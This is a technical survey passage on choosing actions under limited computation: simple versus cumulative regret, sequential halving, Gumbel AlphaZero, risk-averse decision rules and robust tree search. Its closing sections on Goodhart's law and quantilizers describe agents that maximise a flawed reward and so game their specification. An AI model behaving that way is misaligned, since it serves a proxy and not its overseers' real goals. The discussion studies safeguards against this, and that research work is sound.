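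They proved that the two goals conflict. Take any sampling rule whose expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function ε(n) on every problem with win-or-lose results. Then for any three or more actions with different winning rates below 1, there is an order in which to list the actions such that

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−D ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best actions and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The theorem allows reordering because a rule that always chose the first action on the list would sometimes be right by luck. For UCB1, ε(n) is ln n, so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. If the agent instead divides its simulations equally and picks the action with the best average, cumulative regret grows in proportion to n, but simple regret falls exponentially.

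The proof relies on the chance that the best action loses all its simulations. An action that always loses looks worthless, and a rule with low cumulative regret must soon stop simulating worthless actions. Suppose the best action wins 60% of the time and the rule stops simulating an action after 3 ln n straight losses. The best action loses its first 3 ln n simulations with probability 0.4^(3 ln n), or about n^(−2.7). If the n simulations were instead split equally among three actions, the best one would lose all n/3 of its simulations with probability 0.4^(n/3).

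A strange rule might favour actions that always lose, so a losing streak doesn't guarantee a bad choice. Bubeck and colleagues therefore consider cases in which the best and worst actions both lose every simulation. The agent cannot tell them apart, so any rule that picks the best one would pick the worst one if they swapped places.

This result has limited importance in practice. With 1,000 simulations, the two probabilities above are about 6 in a billion and less than 10⁻¹³², a difference an agent would never notice. Bubeck and colleagues say their theorem describes only very large n. At moderate n they recommend UCB sampling over an equal split, especially with many actions, because UCB quickly concentrates on the promising ones. Their experiments with 20 actions showed this advantage, though an equal split sometimes did well in the first 80 or so simulations. They also found that choosing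 the action with the best average worked better in practice than choosing the most simulated one, although they could prove more about choosing the most simulated. Other programs choose the final action by lower confidence bounds.

### A different rule for the first move

Tolpin and Shimony replaced UCT only at the root of the tree, as Hay and colleagues did in Go. Deeper in the tree, UCT keeps returning to the best continuations, which helps the program estimate what each position is worth under sensible play.

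Two rules have been tried in place of UCB1 at the root. ½-greedy gives half of the simulations to the action with the best average and divides the rest equally among the others. When there are many actions, its proven upper bound on simple regret falls about twice as fast with n, the number of simulations, as the bound for an equal split. The other rule replaces ln n in the UCB1 formula with √n. This makes the exploration bonus about 1.5 times as large after 100 simulations and 3.3 times as large after 10,000, so the program keeps trying actions other than the one with the best average.

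Tolpin and Shimony ran three sets of experiments:

- In 10,000 random problems with 32 actions and no tree, both rules had lower simple regret than UCB1 at every number of simulations.
- In two-level trees with 16 or 64 moves at the root, one of the two combined methods always had the lowest regret, and the advantage over UCT grew with the number of moves. The √n version lost to plain UCT only when simulations were few. The researchers had designed these trees to defeat an equal split, by pairing end points so that every move averaged 0.5 if the program sampled them evenly.
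- In a standard test problem about sailing a boat across a lake, plain UCT did worse than both methods and was much more sensitive to the constant c. ½-greedy lost to UCT only in a small range of values of c.

They also tested a root rule based on rough upper limits for the value of each simulation, and report that it did even better. These limits are similar to, but simpler than, the ones Hay and colleagues used in Go.

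### Sequential halving

Under all these rules, the agent chooses simulations one at a time and never rules out an action. An agent that knows its budget in advance can plan the whole allocation. Sequential halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh published in 2013, divides the budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the actions after each round. With 8 actions and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of 8 simulations each. The table shows a possible run in which each simulation returns a score out of 100.

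| Round | Simulations per action | Average scores so far | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a 62, b 55, c 71, d 40, e 66, f 35, g 58, h 49 | a, c, e, g |
| 2 | 2 | a 60, c 57, e 64, g 52 | a, e |
| 3 | 4 | a 63, e 61 | a |

The two finalists get 7 simulations each, whereas an equal split would have given every action 3. If single scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the finalists' true values differ by 5, then 7 simulations each rank the two correctly about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for 3 simulations each.

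The method is weakest in the first round. Suppose one action is better than the other seven by 5, and those seven are equally good. The best action gets only one score in that round, and about a third of the time that score puts it in the bottom half, which eliminates it permanently. UCB1 would eventually try it again.

With larger budgets, mistakes like this become rare. For a fixed budget of n simulations of K actions, the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors, as exp(−cn/(H ln K)), where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the worse actions. Δᵢ is the gap between the value of action i and that of the best action. Sequential halving has a guarantee of this form. If every gap is half as large, H quadruples, and so does the number of simulations the agent needs for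 the same error bound.

### Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns to play board games by combining tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. MuZero also learns its own model of the game. Both train the network to imitate the results of the search, so training fails if the search doesn't improve on the network's suggestions. A Go player may have more than 300 legal moves, so a search with a few dozen simulations can't try them all. AlphaZero's search then isn't guaranteed to find an improvement.

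In 2022 Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the root rule with sequential halving in two programs, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero. The programs first sample a limited set of different moves by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the network's log-probabilities and keeping the moves with the highest totals, so moves with higher probabilities are more likely to be kept. Sequential halving then divides the simulations among these moves, ranking them by the same totals plus a term that increases with each move's estimated value.

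If the value estimates are exact, the move this procedure selects is on average at least as good as one drawn directly from the network. The new programs matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari games, and did much better than the originals with few simulations. However, the network's suggestions act partly as a prior, since a good move will rarely enter the first round if the network gives it a very low probability.

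### Best-arm identification in game trees

An agent without a fixed budget can instead keep simulating until it is confident enough in its choice. This is one version of best-arm identification, which Kaufmann and Koolen (2017) extend to game trees of any depth in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*. Their methods guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent chooses a move whose value is within ε of the best.

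The program gives each end point of the tree a confidence interval based on that point's own simulations, then works out an interval for every position above. Where the player moves, it takes the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit among the available moves, and where the opponent moves, it takes the lowest of each. If all the intervals at the end points are correct, the intervals above them are correct too.

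For example, suppose the player can move to X or Y, and the opponent has two replies to each:

| | First reply | Second reply | Interval for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Y | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The program compares the leading move, X, with the rival that has the highest upper limit, Y. It simulates whichever has the wider interval, here Y, and follows the opponent's first reply, which is the most dangerous because its lower limit is only 0.2. If more simulations narrow that reply's value to between 0.25 and 0.38, Y can't be worth more than 0.38, while X is worth at least 0.4. The program then stops simulating and plays X without returning to Y's second reply. Alpha-beta pruning skips replies for the same reason, but treats each score as exact.

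Kaufmann and Koolen tested two versions of their method on 10,000 random trees with three levels and 10 moves per position, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. Both needed about 142,000 simulations on average. FindTopWinner, an earlier method that samples all remaining end points equally and removes poor ones in rounds, needed about 2.25 million. None of the methods made an error, although the settings allowed errors in 10% of cases, so all of them probably sampled more than necessary. On a tree with only nine end points, the two versions used about 2,400 simulations, while the theoretical minimum was about 460.

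A stopping rule of this kind is hard to combine with a deadline, because the number of simulations depends on gaps that the agent doesn't know. The probability of missing the best move can also be too strict a measure. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that this probability is always an upper limit on simple regret, but if two moves are worth 0.500 and 0.499, choosing the worse one gives a regret of only 0.001. A tolerance ε avoids wasting simulations on such a pair, but the agent has to choose ε in advance.

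The guarantee also covers only sampling error. Kaufmann and Koolen define the value of an end point as the average result of the simulations run from it. If a program finishes its simulated games with random moves, that average may differ greatly from the position's value under good play, and running more simulations will not correct the difference.

### Simulating the noisiest actions

UCB1's bonus depends on how often the agent has simulated an action but not on how much its results vary. *Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. One action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so its average is 0.6. Another always gives very close to 0.59. After 40 simulations of each, the first might average only 0.42 by bad luck. A bonus of 1/√40, or 0.16, raises its score to just under 0.58, which is still below the second action's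 average. The agent therefore ignores the first action, although almost all the remaining uncertainty is about it.

Their method, VarDE, estimates how much one more simulation of each action would reduce the variance of a smoothed version of the highest average. It simulates the action with the largest value of

wᵢ² σ̂ᵢ² / (nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)),

where σ̂ᵢ² is the variance of the action's results so far. The weight wᵢ is proportional to e^(x̄ᵢ/τ), so actions with higher averages count for more, and the temperature τ controls how strongly. In the long run, each action's share of the simulations is proportional to wᵢσᵢ. If the standard deviations of 1 and 4 in the two-action example described single simulations of A and B, then with τ = 1 about 87% of the simulations would go to B.

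Luong and colleagues proved that the probability of missing the best action falls exponentially as the budget grows. They then compared VarDE with earlier methods on four benchmarks, with 20,000 runs each. The table shows how often each method chose a wrong action.

| Simulations | Equal split | Sequential halving | Best earlier method | VarDE, τ = 0.05 | VarDE, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
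| 1,200 | 33.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 38.7% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 200 | 28.5% | 15.8% | 9.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| 150 | 33.0% | 19.6% | 11.9% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

VarDE had the lowest error rate on every benchmark, but only if τ could differ between benchmarks. With τ fixed at 0.05, it had a higher error rate than the best earlier method on the third benchmark, and its lead on the fourth is small enough to be due to chance. Successive rejects, an older method that drops one action at a time, beat sequential halving on all four.

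Luong and colleagues tested VarDE in tree search on the sailing problem, a taxi problem, a slippery frozen lake and artificial trees. They report that it recommended the best policies throughout planning in sailing and on the frozen lake, and estimated the root's value most accurately in the artificial trees. The comparison included UCT and several methods that add randomness to the search, but not sequential halving. They also caution that variance estimates are unreliable early in a search, which is when an agent with a short deadline has to use them.

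### Decisions the agent cannot simulate

Sampling rules don't help when an agent can't draw samples of an action's value. For instance, it might have to choose between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some very distant binary digit of pi is 1. It can't compute the digit, and there is nothing random to simulate.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace simulations with experience from a long sequence of decisions. For each decision, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis is any rule, typically one that a program can compute quickly, that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The theory has two requirements:

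1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards it actually gets, on average.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

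Neither requirement is enough alone. For example, an agent could satisfy the first by always taking the worse option and expecting little from it. Together, they lead to sensible bets on the digits of pi. Suppose that each day the agent can either take a known payment x, which changes from day to day, or bet on a new distant digit. A hypothesis that recommends the payment and promises exactly x is always accurate, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If no fast program can predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49, or any other value below 0.5, also does well in tests. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much, which means betting when x is below 0.5 and taking the payment when x is above it.

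Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, up to its account balance. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can bid again later, and the agent reduces this allowance over time so that the reward lost to failed tests is almost zero per decision. If the i-th hypothesis on the list gets 1/(n i²) at decision n, the first receives about 9.8 in total over 10,000 decisions. If it has to outbid a reliable rival at 0.6 and its recommendations earn only 0.5, it loses at least 0.1 per test on average, so its allowance covers at most about 100 tests.

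If a fast program can identify an option and a reward it guarantees, the agent's average reward will provably be, in the limit, at least the average of those guarantees. It will also be at least the average payoff of an option whose results, like the digits of pi, are unpredictable to programs with limited computing time.

The theory doesn't use regret, because in some problems no deterministic agent can keep regret low. In one example, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, it gets 0.5 less than the other would have given. An agent that satisfies both requirements learns to take the 0.5. Randomising would make low regret possible, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomising.

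These guarantees hold only in the limit of an endless sequence of decisions. The agent may bet badly on pi for any finite number of days, and the theory doesn't specify how to use ten hours of computing time on one hard problem. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify this for every problem. Their agent also relies on some prior assumptions. They compare its set of hypotheses to the range of possibilities a Bayesian prior allows, and the size of each hypothesis's allowance affects which ones the agent tests first.

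### Small budgets

A Bayesian can make a similar objection to the guarantees for simulations, since an agent about to act has a small budget and the guarantees are informative only for large ones. Bubeck and colleagues prove that with an equal split of n simulations among K actions, expected simple regret is at most

2√(K ln K / (n + K)),

whatever the true values are. For 8 actions and 24 simulations, this limit is 1.44. Values lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1 anyway, and the guarantee says nothing. It takes about 6,600 simulations to bring the limit down to 0.1. One of their guarantees for UCB sampling doesn't even apply until the agent has run about 72,000 simulations, if there are 8 actions, the smallest gap is 0.1 and the constant in the formula is 2. They acknowledge that little can be said about small n. An agent with a prior, by contrast, can calculate its expected regret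 at any budget, such as the 0.57 in the two-action example before it does any more computing.

Defenders of these rules can reply that the figure of 0.57 is correct only if the prior is correct, and that a rule may perform far better than its guarantee. With 150 simulations, sequential halving lowered the error rate from 33% to under 20% in tests by Luong and colleagues, and Gumbel AlphaZero improved most on AlphaZero when simulations were few. But those tests did not include a method that starts from a prior over the actions' values. The Bayesian program of Tesauro and colleagues needed fewer trials than UCT even with a wrong prior, but UCT's rule is designed for low cumulative regret, so this result is weak evidence of how the program would compare with sequential halving.

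## Penalising uncertain estimates

A cautious agent lowers an action's score because the estimate behind it is unreliable. The simplest way is to use a lower confidence bound,

μᵢ − kσᵢ,

where μᵢ is the estimate for action i, σᵢ is its standard error and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 1, action A scores 10 − 1 = 9 and action B scores 10.5 − 4 = 6.5, so the agent takes A. It would do the same for any k above 1/6.

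Shrinkage also led to A, under a prior with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. An agent with no prior to shrink towards can therefore reach the same decision by subtracting a standard error. But the two methods don't always agree:

| Raw estimates | Prior (mean, sd) | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B | Better on average | Cautious choice (k = 1) | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
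| 10 and 10.5 | 9, 2 | 9.80 | 9.30 | A | A | 0 |
| 10 and 10.5 | 9, 10 | 9.99 | 10.29 | B | A | 0.30 |
| 8 and 7.5 | 9, 2 | 8.20 | 8.70 | B | A | 0.50 |

In each row, the agent makes the same cautious choice whether it penalises the raw estimates or the posterior beliefs. Shrinkage can raise or lower an estimate and has little effect under a wide prior, whereas the penalty always lowers the estimate by the same amount. The penalty can therefore substitute for a missing prior when noisy estimates are higher than actions of that kind are usually worth. In other cases, it may only reduce the value the agent obtains.

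### Other cautious rules

Four other rules are common:

- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, the agent ranks actions by their average result in the worst tenth of cases.
- Exponential utility assigns an outcome v the utility −e^(−av), where a larger a means more caution. The agent ranks actions by −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aV)], the certain payoff with the same expected utility.
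- The worst-case rule considers a set of models, any of which might be correct. If Vₘ(i) is the expected value of action i under model m, the agent picks the action with the highest minₘ Vₘ(i).
- Minimax regret uses the same models but compares each action with the best one available under each model. The agent picks the action with the lowest maxₘ [maxⱼ Vₘ(j) − Vₘ(i)].

If the agent's belief is a normal distribution, several of these rules are almost the same. CVaR for the worst tenth is μ − 1.755σ, which is a lower confidence bound, and the exponential score is μ − aσ²/2. The rules can differ more under other distributions, as in this example, where an agent chooses among four actions whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely scenarios occurs.

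| Action | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| S | 0 | 4 | 14 | 22 |

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | S |
| Highest mean minus one standard deviation | 5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | P |
| Highest CVaR, worst half | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | Q |
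| Exponential utility, a = 0.1 | 5 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 | Q |
| Best worst case | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | P |
| Lowest maximum regret | 17 | 8 | 4 | 5 | R |

The last two rules treat the scenarios as models and ignore their probabilities. The degree of caution matters as much as the choice of rule. With exponential utility, the agent picks S when a = 0.05, R when a = 0.07, Q when a = 0.1 and P when a = 1.5.

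Subtracting a standard deviation can also lead to a clearly bad choice, because it penalises unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. Suppose an action yields 5 in three of the four scenarios and 15 in the fourth. Its mean is 7.5 and its standard deviation is 4.3, so it scores 3.2, and the agent prefers P, which always yields 5. This can't happen if the agent ranks actions by a fixed quantile of their payoffs. When the agent's belief is normal, a lower confidence bound is such a quantile. For k = 1, the action's value has about a 16% chance of falling below the bound.

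Rostek (2010) derived a rule of this kind from axioms about preferences. The lowest quantile gives the worst-case rule, and the highest gives choice by the best possible outcome. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent using quantiles only needs to rank outcomes, not measure how much better one is than another. They find the best policy by solving a series of expected-utility problems, each with a target. In the table, suppose the agent wants the highest payoff it can reach with a probability of at least 75%. It first tries a target of 5, then raises it. For each target, it assigns a utility of 1 to payoffs that reach the target and 0 to the rest. Q reaches 7 in three scenarios out of four, but no action reaches 8 that often, so the agent picks Q.

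### Worst cases and regret

Unlike expected regret, minimax regret considers only the largest possible loss and needs no probabilities. Liang, Chan and colleagues (2026) chose it for teams of robots that collect supplies in *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning*. For each kind of supply, the robots know one place that certainly has it and others that might. Liang and colleagues argue that probabilities are often unavailable the first time robots explore an area, and that worst-case planning is too conservative because it undervalues exploration.

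For example, suppose a robot needs supplies. One source, 10 minutes away, certainly has them, and another, 2 minutes away, might. Checking the nearby source first takes 2 minutes if the supplies are there and 12 minutes in total if they aren't. Going straight to the certain source always takes 10 minutes, so a planner that minimises the worst-case time never explores the nearby one, however likely it is to have supplies. But going straight to the certain source has a maximum regret of 8 minutes, because the supplies might have been nearby, while checking first has a maximum regret of 2 minutes.

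Regret also has a drawback, because an option the agent never takes can change its choice. Suppose the agent in the payoff table discovers a fifth action with a payoff of 12 in scenario 1 and 0 otherwise. The maximum regret of R rises from 4 to 10, while that of Q stays at 8, so the agent switches from R to Q. A search program keeps discovering new actions, so its ranking of two old ones could change even if it gets no new information about either.

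### Chance in the world and errors in the estimate

In the payoff table, the agent knows each action's payoff in each scenario and is unsure only about which scenario will occur. But in the two-action example, the standard deviations of 1 and 4 describe errors in the agent's estimates. Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022), in *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, trace a similar distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for cases with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases without them.

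An agent can be averse to uncertainty in its estimates without being averse to variation in payoffs, and vice versa. Suppose a backgammon program knows that move C leads to a payoff of 20 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 10. Move D leads to a fixed payoff, which the program estimates at 9 with an error standard deviation of 4. If the program scores each move by a lower confidence bound, set one standard deviation of error below the estimated average, C gets 10 and D gets 5, so it picks C. If it instead takes its estimate of D at face value and scores each move by the average of the worst half of its outcomes, C gets 0 and D gets 9, so it picks D.

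What a rule measures therefore depends on the distribution that the agent gives it:

| Rule | Usual input | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | standard error of an action's average | estimation error |
| CVaR or exponential utility | distribution of outcomes | chance in the world |
| CVaR or exponential utility | belief about an action's average | estimation error |
| Worst case or minimax regret | expected values under several models | differences between the models |

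More simulations reduce the standard error, so a penalty for estimation error shrinks as the agent computes, while a penalty for chance remains. If a program adds the two variances, C has a total of 100 and D has 16, so C looks more uncertain even though only D would benefit from further analysis.

### Optimism while searching, caution while acting

A program can add a bonus for uncertainty during search, as UCB1 and UCT do, and still subtract a penalty at the final choice, because mistakes at the two stages have different consequences. If the program overrates an action during search, it simulates that action more and the estimate falls, which wastes only some computing time. If it underrates an action and stops simulating it, the mistake is never corrected. At the final choice, there are no more simulations to correct an overrated action, and choosing it has real consequences.

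With a bonus or penalty of one standard error, the agent in the two-action example has optimistic scores of 11 for A and 14.5 for B, and pessimistic scores of 9 and 6.5. It should examine B next, and take A if it has to act immediately. Calculating the value of computation led to the same two decisions without a bonus or penalty, so an agent that is optimistic during search doesn't have to be pessimistic when it acts. A final penalty helps mainly when the estimates are biased upwards or when a bad mistake would do more harm than they reflect. Some Go engines and language-model sampling methods use one.

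### Robust tree search

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) combined optimistic exploration with pessimistic values in one tree search. They were concerned about errors that arise when a simulator does not match the world, which more simulations from the same simulator cannot remove.

Their program starts from the simulator's estimated probabilities and considers every alternative set of probabilities within a distance ρ of them. It values an action by its lowest expected value under any of these alternatives:

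Q(s, a) = min R(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′) V(s′).

Here the minimum of R is the lowest expected reward in the allowed range, P ranges over the allowed probabilities of the next state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a step leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. An ordinary backup gives 8. If the allowed range lets the probability of the good state fall to 0.7, the robust backup gives 7.

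The program adds an exploration bonus to these pessimistic values during the search, then chooses the action with the highest pessimistic value, leaving out the bonus. Dam and colleagues proved that the error in the root's estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of simulations n grows, as in ordinary tree search. However, the estimate approaches the worst-case value, so it will remain too low if the simulator is accurate.

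The experiments used three measures of the distance between models, with 100 runs per setting and ρ = 0.5. In one test, an agent crosses a four-by-four frozen lake with holes and sometimes slips in a random direction. The table compares the ordinary version with the robust version that uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.

| Slip rate assumed in planning | Actual slip rate 0.1: ordinary, robust | Actual slip rate 0.3: ordinary, robust | Actual slip rate 0.5: ordinary, robust |
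|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100% | 71%, 72% | 34%, 45% |
| 0.1 | 65%, 97% | 41%, 68% | 21%, 38% |
| 0.3 | 15%, 58% | 10%, 32% | 7%, 20% |

The robust version does much better in most of the table, but it may have helped the agent search rather than protected it from a wrong model. When the actual slip rate was 0.3, the ordinary planner succeeded 10% of the time if it knew this rate and 71% of the time if it assumed no slipping. A correct model shouldn't make an agent so much worse, so the ordinary planner probably failed to find good plans within its 4,000 simulations when the simulator was noisy. When both planners assumed no slipping, the ordinary one was competitive, and the two other robust versions did worse than it in several cases.

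In another test, a gambler starts with 5 units and bets until reaching 10 or losing everything. Dam and colleagues report that the ordinary planner often bet everything at once and failed when the real odds were worse than expected, while the robust planners made smaller bets and kept more capital. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the game's rules. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, betting one unit at a time reaches 10 about 88% of the time. With a 40% chance, it reaches 10 only about 12% of the time, whereas betting all 5 units at once succeeds 40% of the time, the best any strategy can do.

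Another experiment with the gambler varied ρ. Low values gave better results when the real odds were at least as good as the planner assumed, and high values gave better results when the odds were worse. Dam and colleagues call their formulation overly conservative and plan to look for less conservative versions.

### Putting caution in the utility function

An older planner placed risk aversion in the utility function instead. Pimentel and Brem (2013), in *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, a paper whose latest references date from 1992, scaled each final state's value V to lie between 0 and 1 and gave it the utility

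U = V^(1−R).

The user sets the robustness factor R. When R is 0, the planner maximises expected value, and raising R makes it more averse to chance. The planner looks ahead a fixed number of actions, averages utilities over the possible results of each action, and chooses the action with the highest average at each decision.

Pimentel and Brem tested it on a robot arm that stacks five blocks. Each block has a worth from 1 to 5, and the final score adds up each block's worth multiplied by its height. Picking up or stacking a block succeeds 72% of the time. Looking six actions ahead, the planner produced these plans:

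| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening actions | put block 1 on a stack, then put block 5 on top of it | put block 5 on a stack at once |
| Best possible score | 51 | 43 |
| Mean score in 10,000 simulations | 32.06 | 31.50 |
| Standard deviation | 9.67 | 6.82 |

The more cautious plan's mean score was less than 2% lower, and its standard deviation was about 29% lower. It needs only two successful actions to get the most valuable block into place, after which the score cannot fall below 23. The other plan needs at least four successful actions to be worthwhile, and leaves a score of 13 if only the first three succeed.

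Both settings are risk-averse, and Pimentel and Brem do not report a result for R = 0, so the experiment does not show the full loss in performance from caution. It also measures only aversion to chance, because the planner is given the 72% success rate and treats its value estimates at the edge of the lookahead as exact, however unreliable they may be.

### Does an expected-utility maximiser need a penalty?

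Pimentel and Brem's planner still maximises expected utility, and many decision theorists would say that no further caution is needed. Alnazer and colleagues review the standard argument for this view. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent knows the probabilities and its preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, it acts as though it maximises expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the result to agents that have only their own beliefs about the probabilities.

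Alnazer and colleagues give the example of a quiz show contestant who can leave with $500,000 or guess the answer to the last question, with equal chances of ending up with $1,000,000 or $32,000. Guessing is worth $516,000 on average. But if the contestant's utility is the square root of the money, leaving has a utility of about 707 and guessing only about 589. The utility function already makes the contestant cautious, and subtracting a further penalty would count the same risk twice.

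The argument is even stronger for estimation error. If 9.99 and 10.29 are the expected utilities of A and B after shrinkage, they already average over every way the estimates could be wrong. B's larger standard deviation may justify examining B further, but not rejecting it.

Defenders of caution can reply that Savage's theorem makes an agent's beliefs consistent but not accurate. Suppose the agent uses the wide prior from the two-action example, with a standard deviation of 10, and takes B. If the narrow prior, with a standard deviation of 2, was right, B is worse than A by 0.50 on average. If the wide prior was right, taking A out of caution is worse than taking B by 0.30 on average. Caution is therefore better if the narrow prior has more than about a 38% chance of being right, given the estimates the agent has seen. A also has the better worst case over the two priors and the lower maximum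 regret.

However, an agent that can state this 38% threshold can also put a probability on each prior and maximise expected utility over both. Without using a penalty, it would then choose A exactly when A is better on average. A penalty is most defensible when the agent has no time for this calculation or cannot list the ways its prior might be wrong.

Irreversible losses are another common reason for caution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes this case for fields such as medicine, where an agent that maximises expected utility on uncertain predictions may accept a significant probability of a poor outcome. It also notes that an agent that never acts would be perfectly safe but useless. Gilbert and colleagues similarly favour quantiles for one-off decisions, when an agent may want to be nearly sure of a satisfactory result.

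A correct utility function would count an irreversible loss in full, even in a one-off decision, but the scoring formulas that programs use often don't. Suppose one route carries a 1% chance that a robot falls down the stairs, and the formula subtracts 5 for the repair when the real loss is 500. The formula then overstates the route's value by 4.95. Using a lower confidence bound might lead the agent to avoid the route, but only if the agent happens to be very uncertain about it, so correcting the formula is more reliable.

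The remaining reply is that an agent that picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so the errors in the estimates it acts on aren't typical of its errors in general. Accurate shrinkage would correct for this, but an agent without it may do better with a penalty. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the damage from optimising an imperfect measure depends critically on how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the true goal worse. The standard deviation is then a poor guide to the danger, because it gives little information about extreme errors.

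### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different safeguard for an agent that does not know how wrong its utility function might be. Her 2016 paper (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015) defines a quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might describe what a person would do in the same situation. If q is 1, the agent imitates that person. As q approaches 0, the agent comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility among those the person might ever take.

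Suppose every action a has a hidden cost c(a) that the utility function omits. Taylor proved that

expected cost of a q-quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution)/q.

A quantilizer discards all but the top fraction q of actions, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If no hidden loss is negative, the expected loss can rise by at most the same factor. For example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the actions a person might take causes a hidden loss of 1,000 and the rest cause none. The person's expected loss is 0.1. A quantilizer's expected loss is at most 1 with q = 0.1, and at most 10 with q = 0.01. A maximiser might choose the harmful action every time because its apparent utility is high, and so lose 1,000 each time.

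Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result as a lower limit on total performance. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of at most k, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured utility minus k/q.

The best q depends on both terms. If the utilities of a person's actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.05, the guarantees are:

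| q | Average measured utility | Maximum expected hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

Lowering q makes selection stricter, which helps at first, but the possible hidden harm then grows much faster than the utility. In practice the agent doesn't know k. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem and also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Lowering q can keep improving apparent performance until the agent suddenly fails.

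The guarantee also depends on hidden effects being harmful or, at best, limited in how good they can be. Carey showed that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than quantilization. If they can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee. The hidden cost could then average zero because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones.

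MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability can multiply over successive actions. Quantilizing with q = 0.1 can make a single action up to 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so an agent that quantilizes three successive actions can make a disastrous sequence up to 1,000 times as likely.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. The driving task rewarded moving to the right, although the real goal was to reach the finish quickly. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better on the true goal than a program trained to maximise the flawed reward.

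The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the driving task and on a pinball game, which was the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The programs only approximated true quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that learning.

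Quantilizing doesn't replace a penalty for errors that the agent can estimate. In the two-action example, suppose a person would take A or B with equal probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks the actions by their raw estimates always takes B, because it doesn't use the standard deviations of 1 and 4.

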